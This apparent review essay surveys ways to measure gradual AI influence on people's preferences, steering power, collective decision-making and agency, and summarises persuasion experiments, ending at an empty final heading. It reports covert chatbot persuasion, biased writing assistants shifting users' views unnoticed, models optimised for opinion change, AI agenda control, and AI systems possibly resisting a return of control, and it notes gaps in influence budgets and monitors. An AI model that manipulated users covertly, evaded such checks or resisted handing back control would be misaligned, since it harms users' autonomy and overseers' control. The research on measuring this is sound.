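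People can have views about their own preferences, and these views might settle which changes are acceptable. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish *meta-preferences*, about what one's preferences are or will become, from *preference-change preferences*, about how they form. A saver might want to become more careful with money but object to an app that exploits her anxiety to make her so. Franklin and colleagues accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character as ways to change preferences, but not manipulation or induced addiction.

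*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that we need to know a user's meta-preferences to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Some users like how a feed changes their tastes, so a rule that penalises every departure from the natural development of those tastes would wrongly penalise changes they welcome.

This standard doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The company could ask new users whether they would like to be more careful with money in ten years. If few said yes, a large shift towards caution would be suspect even if nobody had planned it. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its platform next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They add that some of these wishes conflict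 directly with the platforms' interests.

Meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, can also be weak. Someone may vaguely wish she were thriftier but care far more about her holidays, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They doubt that designers can solve this by asking what she would want after calm reflection with full information. Preferring calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel their true wishes emerge in emotional moments.

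Ten years later, a change of mind is also hard to interpret. The saver who once wanted to stay bold and now prefers caution may have learned from experience or absorbed the assistant's attitude. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues more generally that developers need to understand how a preference changed before deciding whether a system should follow it. A record of what users wanted at the start would help investigators, but it would not cover people who never used the assistant, such as the savers' children, who may grow up just as cautious.

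### Safe shifts and the reference path

Carroll and colleagues took a more modest approach in their 2022 simulation of a feed. They named some changes in users' tastes that seemed fairly harmless, called them *safe shifts*, and proposed flagging anything that departed far from them, rather than defining which changes were bad. It counted as safe for users to keep their starting tastes or to change as they would with a random feed. The random feed stood in for an ideal that nobody can observe, in which people have access to all content and can take it in.

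They measured the departure from a safe path as follows:

distance = value by current tastes − value by tastes on the safe path

By this measure, the long-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation was 8.58 points from the random-feed path, and the penalised version was 0.71. Measured from users' starting tastes, the penalised version was at −0.93, meaning that the chosen items suited users' old tastes slightly better than their new ones. The researchers treat a large distance as a reason to investigate, because any list of safe shifts will leave out some good ones.

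The result depends heavily on the reference path. The savings assistant's users ended with 35% in shares. Suppose similar people with a human adviser ended with 40%.

| Reference path | Share of savings in shares after ten years | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the start | 60% | 25 points |
| Life without the assistant | 50% | 15 points |
| A human adviser | 40% | 5 points |

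All of these comparisons are reasonable, and a company accused of making its users timid would presumably choose the last. A random path makes some sense for a video feed but would be absurd here, because it would mean random financial advice.

Life without the system isn't necessarily a neutral comparison either. Carroll and colleagues ask what a monitor should conclude if people would have become more polarised without the recommender. They also list several things "without the recommender" could mean, including a feed in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

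### An influence budget

A reference path also makes it possible to limit influence without judging each change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget that caps how far a system may move a person in one step and caps the total movement at *B*.

If a step means one week's movement away from the reference path, the rules are:

each week's movement ≤ 0.01

sum of all weekly movements ≤ B

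Without the second rule, a system could move people by 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 in a year while obeying the weekly cap. If the unit is a standard deviation and opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would turn an even split into roughly 70 to 30. Over ten years, the weekly cap would barely limit the system, since it would allow a shift of 5.2 standard deviations.

The total cap isn't enough by itself either. With B set at 0.1, a system could use the entire budget in the week before an election and raise support from 50% to about 54%. With both caps, it would need at least ten weeks to do this, which would give others some time to notice. It would then have no budget left for the rest of the decade.

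Kanwal and Tran's description doesn't match their formula. They describe the smaller cap as the largest shift permitted in a single step, which fits this arithmetic. But the formula measures how far the person is from the reference path at each moment, not how far she has moved since the previous one. Under the formula, a cap of 0.01 would never let her get more than 0.01 away from the path. If she stayed at that distance, the sum would still keep growing, reaching 0.52 after a year. A regulator would have to choose between these versions.

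The formula can also miss influence on a whole population, because it compares averages. If the assistant made half its users very cautious and the other half equally reckless, the average would not move and the measured influence would be zero. When people use several systems, the influence allowed under each system's limit could also add up to a large total.

Even a well-measured budget treats good and bad influence alike. An assistant that helped people stop gambling would use up its budget as fast as one that got them started. Kanwal and Tran accept that a reference path without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harm such as addiction or discrimination. Their framework leaves open the size of the budget B, the unit of distance and the reference path, and they haven't tested it on people.

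They also propose that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. This may be the easiest of their rules to apply to the savers. If users have become cautious because they now greatly overestimate how often shares lose money over twenty years, a monitor can object without deciding how cautious anyone should be. But a monitor using only this rule would miss a shift in values among users who have their facts right.

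### Who may set the reference path

The company knows the most about the system but profits from a lenient comparison. Users can speak for themselves, but not for neighbours and children whom the system affects indirectly. An elected government has a better claim to speak for everyone, but it may want to decide what citizens believe.

Researchers also disagree about what the path should look like. Using people's present values would at least stop whoever is in charge from inventing new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that values change anyway as culture drifts and generations replace each other, so a system tied to old preferences fits society less and less. Until 1965, a married woman in France couldn't open a bank account without her husband's consent. A financial assistant tied to the values behind that law would have helped preserve them.

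*Position* (2026) argues that AI should be aligned with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, and that no neutral path exists. On this view, AI either reinforces or weakens the values that hold existing institutions in place. For example, a system that only repeats, fluently, what people already think can strengthen their favouritism towards their own group. This is a good reason not to assume that leaving values alone is harmless. But somebody still has to decide which values deserve weakening, and the people who hold them will dispute the choice.

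Leaving the decision to the people who will live with the result has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because it judges the whole course of change by the preferences people have at the end. One of Kanwal and Tran's rules works much the same way for an individual. The argument for this approach is that if the savers' grandchildren are content with their caution, it may seem presumptuous to object on behalf of people who are dead.

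Suppose the assistant had made people bolder instead. Their grandchildren might have grown up admiring risk and been just as content. If people would approve whichever way the assistant had pushed them, their approval is no evidence that the change was good. The original users' disapproval doesn't prove the change was wrong either, since parents, advertisers and earlier institutions shaped their values too, and some changes they would have hated may be improvements.

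Later regret is more informative than later approval. If users' grandchildren wish they were less cautious, despite growing up with an assistant that encouraged caution, that counts against the assistant's influence. But if a system changes people thoroughly enough, they might never feel that regret.

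## Measures of steering power and of human say

An investigator does not need to decide which changes in users would be wrong before asking how large a change a company could cause. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure this with what they call *performative power*, the largest average change a firm can cause in a population by changing its algorithm. They intended it for competition authorities, which find it hard to judge a platform's dominance when its service is free and the limits of its market are unclear. The definition also applies to other outcomes, if they can be measured.

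The name comes from *performativity*, the effect of a prediction on the thing it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic app. If the app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. An app with three users would have no such effect, so the size of the effect indicates how much power the app's operator has.

### The largest average change

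To use the definition, an investigator has to choose a population, an outcome, a way of measuring the distance between two outcomes, and a list of actions the firm could take. Then

P = largest value, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) across all people u

Here z(u) is what a person does now, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm took action f.

Suppose 1,000 people search a shopping site for a kettle. The site swaps its top two results, and 120 people buy a different kettle than they otherwise would have. If the distance is 1 for a different choice and 0 for the same choice, the average distance is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 0.12. Another change to the site might have altered 300 people's choices, so 0.12 is a lower bound on the site's performative power.

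In practice, an investigator would show the two rankings to randomly chosen groups and compare how often each group buys the first kettle. This comparison can understate the change. If 80 of the 120 switched away from that kettle and 40 switched to it, its sales would fall by only 40, and the experiment would give a lower bound of 0.04. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget has a similar weakness. Performative power includes both movements in principle, but a simple experiment would not detect all of them.

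The two measures also differ because a budget limits how far a system has moved people from a reference path, whereas performative power measures how far the firm could move them from where they are today. A firm can have a lot of performative power and never use it. Hardt and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to investigate and stress that power is not the same as harm. For example, a site that could get 12% of its shoppers to buy a safer kettle has the same power as one that could get them to buy a worse one.

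### What a firm gains by steering

Krueger and colleagues' worry was that a system could raise its prediction score by making people more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much this can help. Compare a firm that trains its model on existing data with one that also takes into account how the model will change people. The second firm's prediction error can be lower by at most

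4 × L × P

where L is the most that the error can change when a person's data change by one unit. With no performative power, a firm gains nothing by steering and can only learn about people as they are.

A regulator would therefore like to show that P is close to zero, but experiments give only a lower bound on P, so they can show that a firm is powerful much more easily than that it isn't. Even if swapping the kettles had changed nobody's choice, some untested action might have changed many.

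Hardt and colleagues also used a simple market model to study how competition affects power. A monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can tailor its decisions to each person, and people's outside options reduce that power. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero.

Competition may be less reassuring for a whole population. If ten assistants each serve a tenth of the population, and each could change the choices of 12% of its own users, each has a power of only 0.012 over the population. If all ten push in the same direction, their combined power is 0.12. Hardt and colleagues discuss this as a danger of collusion between firms, but assistants trained for the same goal, such as retention, could push in the same direction without any agreement. Measuring each firm separately would miss this combined power.

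### Breaks in the page layout

An investigator can sometimes get a lower bound on steering power without running an experiment, because a page has a limited number of places. A search engine scores advertisements on a nearly continuous scale, but the highest-scoring one gets the first slot and the next one gets the second. Two advertisements with nearly identical scores can therefore end up in different slots. If clicks jump at the point where the slot changes, the slot probably caused the jump, since the advertisements on either side are otherwise so similar.

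Hardt and colleagues call their method *discrete display design*. A firm could adjust its scores slightly so that the top two items swapped places for everyone. If each person's response depends only on what that person sees, the effect on the population is the average effect of the swap on individuals, and performative power must be at least that large.

They applied this to an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, which found that moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or about one click in 200 showings. Advertisements in the second slot received only 0.0233 clicks per showing, so this was a 21% increase. Anyone who reports performative power should give both the absolute change and the starting level, because a small absolute change can be a large relative one.

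### Measured power in online search

The effect is much larger for ordinary search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) had 85 volunteers use a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search pages, and collected 45,625 usable clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, nearly all on Google.

People clicked on the first result 43% of the time when results appeared in Google's own order. When the extension moved that result to second place, they clicked on it 24% of the time, which gives a lower bound of 0.19. Swapping the first and third results gave a lower bound of 0.27.

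Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. But Google's first choice did better in first place than the other results did there, so part of its 43% came from being more relevant.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where a shopping box appeared, which were 3.2% of the total, moving the first result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes cost it 66% of its clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure to estimate Google's power over a price-comparison website. They suppose that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google and that the site is in one of the top two places for 70% of those visits. They also reduce the 66% by a fifth, because the effect on a second-placed site may be smaller:

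0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

On these assumptions, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. The shares are invented for illustration, but in its case over Google's shopping service, the European Commission reported that up to 82% of traffic to such sites came through Google in 2012.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the volunteers' habits may not match those of the public. The changes were also small, which is one reason these figures are lower bounds. Larger changes can drive people away. In the Commission's case, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

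For slow change, the bigger limitation is that these numbers describe clicks made within seconds. An investigator could apply the same definition to a political attitude measured five years later, but the estimation method might not work, because it assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect this assumption to hold over a short period, since people generally don't see each other's clicks. Over five years it fails wherever influence is indirect, as in the town that lost its greengrocer.

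### Who can settle a decision

Performative power describes a crowd in which each person makes their own choice. Councils, boards and parliaments decide together, and an AI system could take over their decisions without changing what any member wants. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this possibility for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and look at *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any member left.

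Three proposed metrics describe decisive coalitions: how they are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to the minimal ones. A committee of five that decides by majority has 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four and the whole committee. The ten groups of three are minimal. The table shows what happens to them when AI systems take some of the seats.

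| AI seats | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI systems only | Fewest humans needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

With one AI member, three of the four humans can still decide any vote among themselves, but they have fewer ways to do so. With three AI members, the AI systems can outvote both humans, who can't win without an AI vote. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so a monitor who recorded only its size would miss these changes.

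Moon and Boudreaux call this route to lost agency *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. In *human disenfranchisement*, people drop out of decision-making. If the committee abolished two of its five human seats because software now handled their business, two people could settle what used to take three, and the size metric would register this change.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and everyone outside it has become irrelevant. By a simple count of seats, the committee with three AI members hasn't reached this point, because nine mixed coalitions could still win. But if the three AI members were copies of one model and always voted alike, no human could win over just one or two of them, and the three would decide everything. Anyone counting coalitions therefore also needs to know whether the AI members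 vote independently.

Taken literally, the end state also includes some harmless arrangements. Five business partners who act only when all of them agree have just one decisive coalition, the whole partnership, but none of them has lost any say to a machine. Whether a count of one is worrying depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether the others can get their power back.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might not regain control from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to exercise it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only if the systems would resist, but the other two could hold even if the systems did whatever people asked.

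### Choosing the options

Moon and Boudreaux's remaining route is *agenda control*, in which an AI system shapes the options that people vote on. Return to a committee of five humans, who now have to decide what to build on an empty plot. They rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Sports hall | Car park |
| Two | Sports hall | Car park | Library |
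| One | Car park | Library | Sports hall |

An AI system studies the proposals and puts two of them to the vote. The library would beat the sports hall by three votes to two, the sports hall would beat the car park by four to one, and the car park would beat the library by three to two. The system can produce any of the three results by choosing the pair. It casts no vote itself, so all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans.

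Preferences don't often form such a neat circle. But even if one option would beat all the others, the system could keep it from winning by leaving it off the agenda. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about options they never see.

An experiment like the one on search results might reveal this, though counting seats can't. A council could have its software draw up two shortlists for some decisions, choose one at random each time, and later compare the results. If the choice of shortlist often determines the outcome, the software has a great deal of power, whoever holds the seats. Recommenders and assistants also set agendas when they choose which videos or recipes a person considers, so performative power can help measure a kind of influence that coalition counts leave out.

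The coalition metrics have other gaps. They suit bodies with known members and rules, but no such body decides what a country eats or finds funny. They also count an official who always signs what the software recommends as a human vote. If four members of a council have always followed the mayor, replacing one of them with an AI system changes the coalition count a good deal but takes little real influence from anyone. A record of how the council voted before AI arrived would help to separate the change in the count from the loss of real influence.

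Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that his team was still developing "agency audits" based on the model. Meanwhile, he suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a system has authority over. He cares more about the trend than about any single figure, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate may leave no human really deciding anything.

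Even a clear trend in how often officials override software can be ambiguous. Suppose they override 80 of its 1,000 recommendations in the first year and only 20 of 1,000 in the third. The software may now make 20 mistakes instead of 80, with the officials catching them all, or it may still make 80, with the officials missing 60.

### Heavy use and lost control

Measuring how much people use AI is easier than finding out who makes the decisions. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and society to monitor gradual disempowerment. Companies, statistical offices and polling firms already publish many adoption figures, so such a dashboard costs little to maintain and can cover many countries.

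People can gain control over their lives by using a tool heavily. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Even if everybody used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any important kind of control. Boudreaux says his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. He also writes down his own ideas before consulting a model, because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him. He would count the same in an adoption figure with or without this precaution.

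The same goes for institutions. Two planning offices might both use AI for 90% of their decisions on building permits, and a dashboard would show 90% for both. But officials in one office might decide each case and have the software draft the letter, while in the other the software decides and officials sign.

The post's remedy is to supplement adoption metrics with other evidence, such as interviews and social science studies of people who use AI in a particular way or sector. In the planning offices, an interviewer could ask officials to explain five recent refusals and to predict what the software would recommend in the next case, because the post treats the ability to predict a system as one sign of empowerment. The post also proposes testing for rubber-stamping by sending people examples they ought to reject. A low override rate would be reassuring if officials caught 48 of 50 faulty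 recommendations planted by the software's operator, but not if they caught only 12.

A commenter on the post agrees that such a test would catch many failures but points out that it focuses on expected ones. Officials may spot a bad recommendation and still let it through because they fear being held liable for overruling the system, or their institution may respond too slowly. Interviews are better for finding these problems, if people feel free to talk about their employers.

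Researchers can also test control directly. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) measures how well people can get a model to produce something specific. In its test of language models, participants see a news headline and a rewritten version, and have five attempts to prompt the model to produce the rewritten one. They may use words from the original but can't dictate the new wording. If a model can write the target headline but its users can't get it to, it adds less to their abilities than a list of its capabilities would suggest. The test doesn't show where people's goals come from, though, and someone could have perfect control over an assistant that had taught her what to ask for.

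Another approach is to study how people use an assistant instead of how often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sorts AI conversations by how far users hand over their decisions, such as when they send romantic messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

Asking people whether they feel disempowered is the easiest remedy on the post's list and probably the weakest. Boudreaux expects the loss of agency to feel like convenience or relief. People's answers may also shift as their expectations change.

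A population could be losing shared knowledge even if every user accurately reported being better off. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model in which good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People add to the shared knowledge by making the effort to learn. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so each person gains from the advice while shared knowledge shrinks. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that in this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain. The model can also have a tipping point, because sustaining shared knowledge takes continual human effort.

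This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result comes from a model, not observation. But it identifies a loss that interviews with satisfied users could easily miss. To detect it, researchers would have to measure what a community knows when the assistant is switched off, starting before people had forgotten much.

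## What experiments have found about influence over weeks and months

Most experiments on AI persuasion are far too short to detect a community losing knowledge. Participants typically have one conversation of about ten minutes and answer the same questions before and after it. A few researchers have contacted participants again a month or two later, and fewer still have changed what people use for weeks at a time. Effects on opinion have generally been smaller in experiments that were closer to ordinary use, although one study of a social media feed is an important exception.

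### One conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model told to argue for a set position, then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

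A month after the first of their three experiments, the researchers again asked people who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions. Between 36 and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four, which is still a lot for nine minutes of conversation. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of the study, says evidence of any effect after a month is comparatively rare in social science. But a single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect would last or keep fading.

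Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. This may be because few people later meet a skilled defender of their conspiracy theory, whereas anyone who changes their mind about taxes will soon hear the other side again.

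Chatbots can also spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and found that models could raise belief in it substantially as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase. A belief that lasts for months unchallenged may therefore be easy to undo if someone challenges it.

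Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points of persuasion, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one it ranked highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. Choosing replies this way is the same kind of optimisation as training on hearts or thumbs-up ratings, but with opinion change as the reward. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

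Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI models with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters, ordinary online workers and several AI models then tried to persuade people by text.

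| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI models' lead disappeared when they had to keep each message to about 50 words and spend a minute and a half on it. Without those limits, they sent nearly 300 words almost instantly. Their lead came largely from supplying more information, which works on people who read all of it, and paid participants have some reason to do so.

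### From opinions to actions

A monitor who tracks only opinions could miss changes in what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults chatted for about seven minutes with a model that either urged them to sign a real petition or discussed something neutral. To sign, they had to visit another website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, where support for the petition rose by a modest 0.15 standard deviations.

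The versions of the chat that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign. The team found no significant correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, it could have missed a moderate one. Exploratory results help explain the pattern, since opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

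An assistant could therefore change a population's behaviour while opinion polls showed no change. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to listen. The researchers caution against assuming the same effect on vaccination or diet.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them sometimes makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that this disclosure reduced persuasion among 1,500 people in the UK who discussed political issues. *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable reduction when a chatbot argued against conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9.1 points with the disclosure. The two results may not conflict. The estimate in *Just the Facts* does not rule out a reduction in persuasion of up to six points, and a warning may matter less when the argument relies on checkable facts. Neither paper helps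 much with unintended influence, because there is no intent to disclose.

### Influence nobody asked for

Matthew Shu and colleagues (2026, *PNAS Nexus*) had participants read an account of a historical event, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919, written by either GPT-4o or Wikipedia's editors. Those who read GPT-4o's default summary expressed more liberal opinions afterwards than those who read Wikipedia, although nobody had asked the model to take a side.

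Wikipedia is the baseline here, and it may be slanted itself. The difference between the two accounts is still useful for monitoring slow change. If millions of pupils switch from one source to the other, their opinions of the past may change too, with no false statement or persuasive prompt for an auditor to find.

AI writing assistants can influence people through words they partly regard as their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write about subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue each sentence and favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice its bias or its effect on them. Reading the same kind of suggestions as a plain list had a weaker effect. Warning people about the bias,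 before or after they wrote, didn't help.

This failure is more worrying than the size of the shift, because warnings are about the easiest remedy to apply. Users may also have trouble recognising the problem. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which people mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help.

A politically biased model can influence users who do not share its politics. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers planned for 150 Democrats and 150 Republicans, and gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral model without disclosing its leaning. Participants discussed obscure political topics with the model and then divided up a budget. Both their opinions and their budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when it ran against their own party. The obscure topics probably helped, since few people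 have firm views on them, but assistants answer many questions of that kind.

The researchers measured these shifts straight after the task. A pupil who reads one slanted summary may forget it within days, or may meet the same slant in the answer to every later question about history. An experiment with one exposure can't show whether forgetting or repetition matters more.

### Two weeks to a month

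Yue Teng, Qianer Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate a set of moral scenarios, then discuss four of them with a persuasive chatbot and another four with a neutral one, according to Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026). Participants' judgments of the scenarios they discussed with the persuasive chatbot shifted. The shift was larger at a two-week follow-up, which 47 people completed, than immediately after the chat.

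If that is right, some influence grows without further persuasion, perhaps because people keep thinking about the arguments, and the outlook for slow steering would change considerably. But Hackenburg and Tappin's far larger study found that well over half of the effect had disappeared after a month. Comparing each person with themselves gives a small sample more statistical power, but 47 people are still too few to overturn that result, and opinions on moral dilemmas may change differently from opinions on policy questions.

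Experiments in which people use a chatbot every day have mostly measured how they feel rather than what they believe. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to type or talk to ChatGPT, and to discuss personal matters, practical ones or anything they liked. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

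The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have sought it out more. They also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't measure the effect of having it at all. The differences between the randomly assigned conditions were smaller and less consistent. Voice, for example, seemed to help people at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among those who used it most.

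In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary one trait, how strongly it sought a personal relationship with the user. Their trials involved 3,532 people in total and included four weeks of repeated use. Over those weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed more signs of attachment and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. They gained no measurable benefit in mental or social health.

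Enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions. An operator who looked only at retention would have seen the attachment, while a ten-minute experiment would have found mainly the enjoyment. The month of exposure also changed how people thought about AI, including whether it could be conscious. This preference shift built up through use, but it concerned the AI system itself and provides little evidence about shifts in politics or diet.

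### Eight weeks of stealth

The experiment that comes closest to gradual steering by an assistant lasted eight weeks. In the preregistered study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third used the same version as the second, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

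A single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 produced by eight weeks of covert influence. On a policy question with two possible answers, the conversation shifted responses by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of covert influence shifted them by 1.

If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and Tappin's study, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect. The weaker stealth effect is also consistent with the other experiments, in which models persuaded by giving many facts to people who had agreed to discuss an issue. A chatbot that slips an argument into an answer about something else has less room for facts, and the user has less reason to think about the argument.

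Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's evidence is the best available on political opinions and assistants like today's, and it should count for more than any number of experiments with ten-minute chats. Multiplying the ten-point effect from a survey experiment by the number of ChatGPT users almost certainly gives far too high an estimate of ChatGPT's influence.

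How far the result extends beyond politics depends on why the effect was small. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and each of those users moved by 0.34 SD, the average over the group would be 0.034 SD. The average would be the same if everyone heard the arguments and barely reacted. For an obscure economic policy, the distinction hardly matters, because an assistant has little chance to influence people's views on a subject they don't raise. But people ask assistants about food, money and their relationships far more often. If covert persuasion works when the subject comes up, it could have a larger effect in those areas.

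The estimate is also imprecise. A simple comparison between two equal thirds of the sample would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD in either direction, or less after adjusting for people's starting views. The true effect could be zero, or two or three times the measured one.

Kalla's chatbot also differed from a long-horizon system in ways that may have weakened it. Its instruction was fixed, whereas a system trained on users' reactions could learn which arguments worked and when to offer them. It discussed the subject only when it came up, but a product can introduce subjects itself, as feeds do. And it argued against what each person already believed, which is harder than encouraging people in a direction they were inclined to take. The feed in the news and outrage example succeeded by finding a taste that grew easily. Nobody has yet run the corresponding eight-week trial with a chatbot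 that learns from users' reactions.

### Weeks and months on a different feed

Social media researchers have more experience with long trials, because they can change the order of posts and leave everything else alone. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on X, run without the company's help, in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The paper compares this to roughly three years of change in these feelings in the United States, but does not show that the effect lasted.

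Meta let outside academics run longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* They switched some users for three months from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources and fewer uncivil ones. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

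Other teams in the same project tested other changes and found similar results. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, with no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the vote. Leaving had little or no effect on polarisation or turnout. It may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump among Facebook users, but the estimate did not meet the standard of proof the team had set.

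### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

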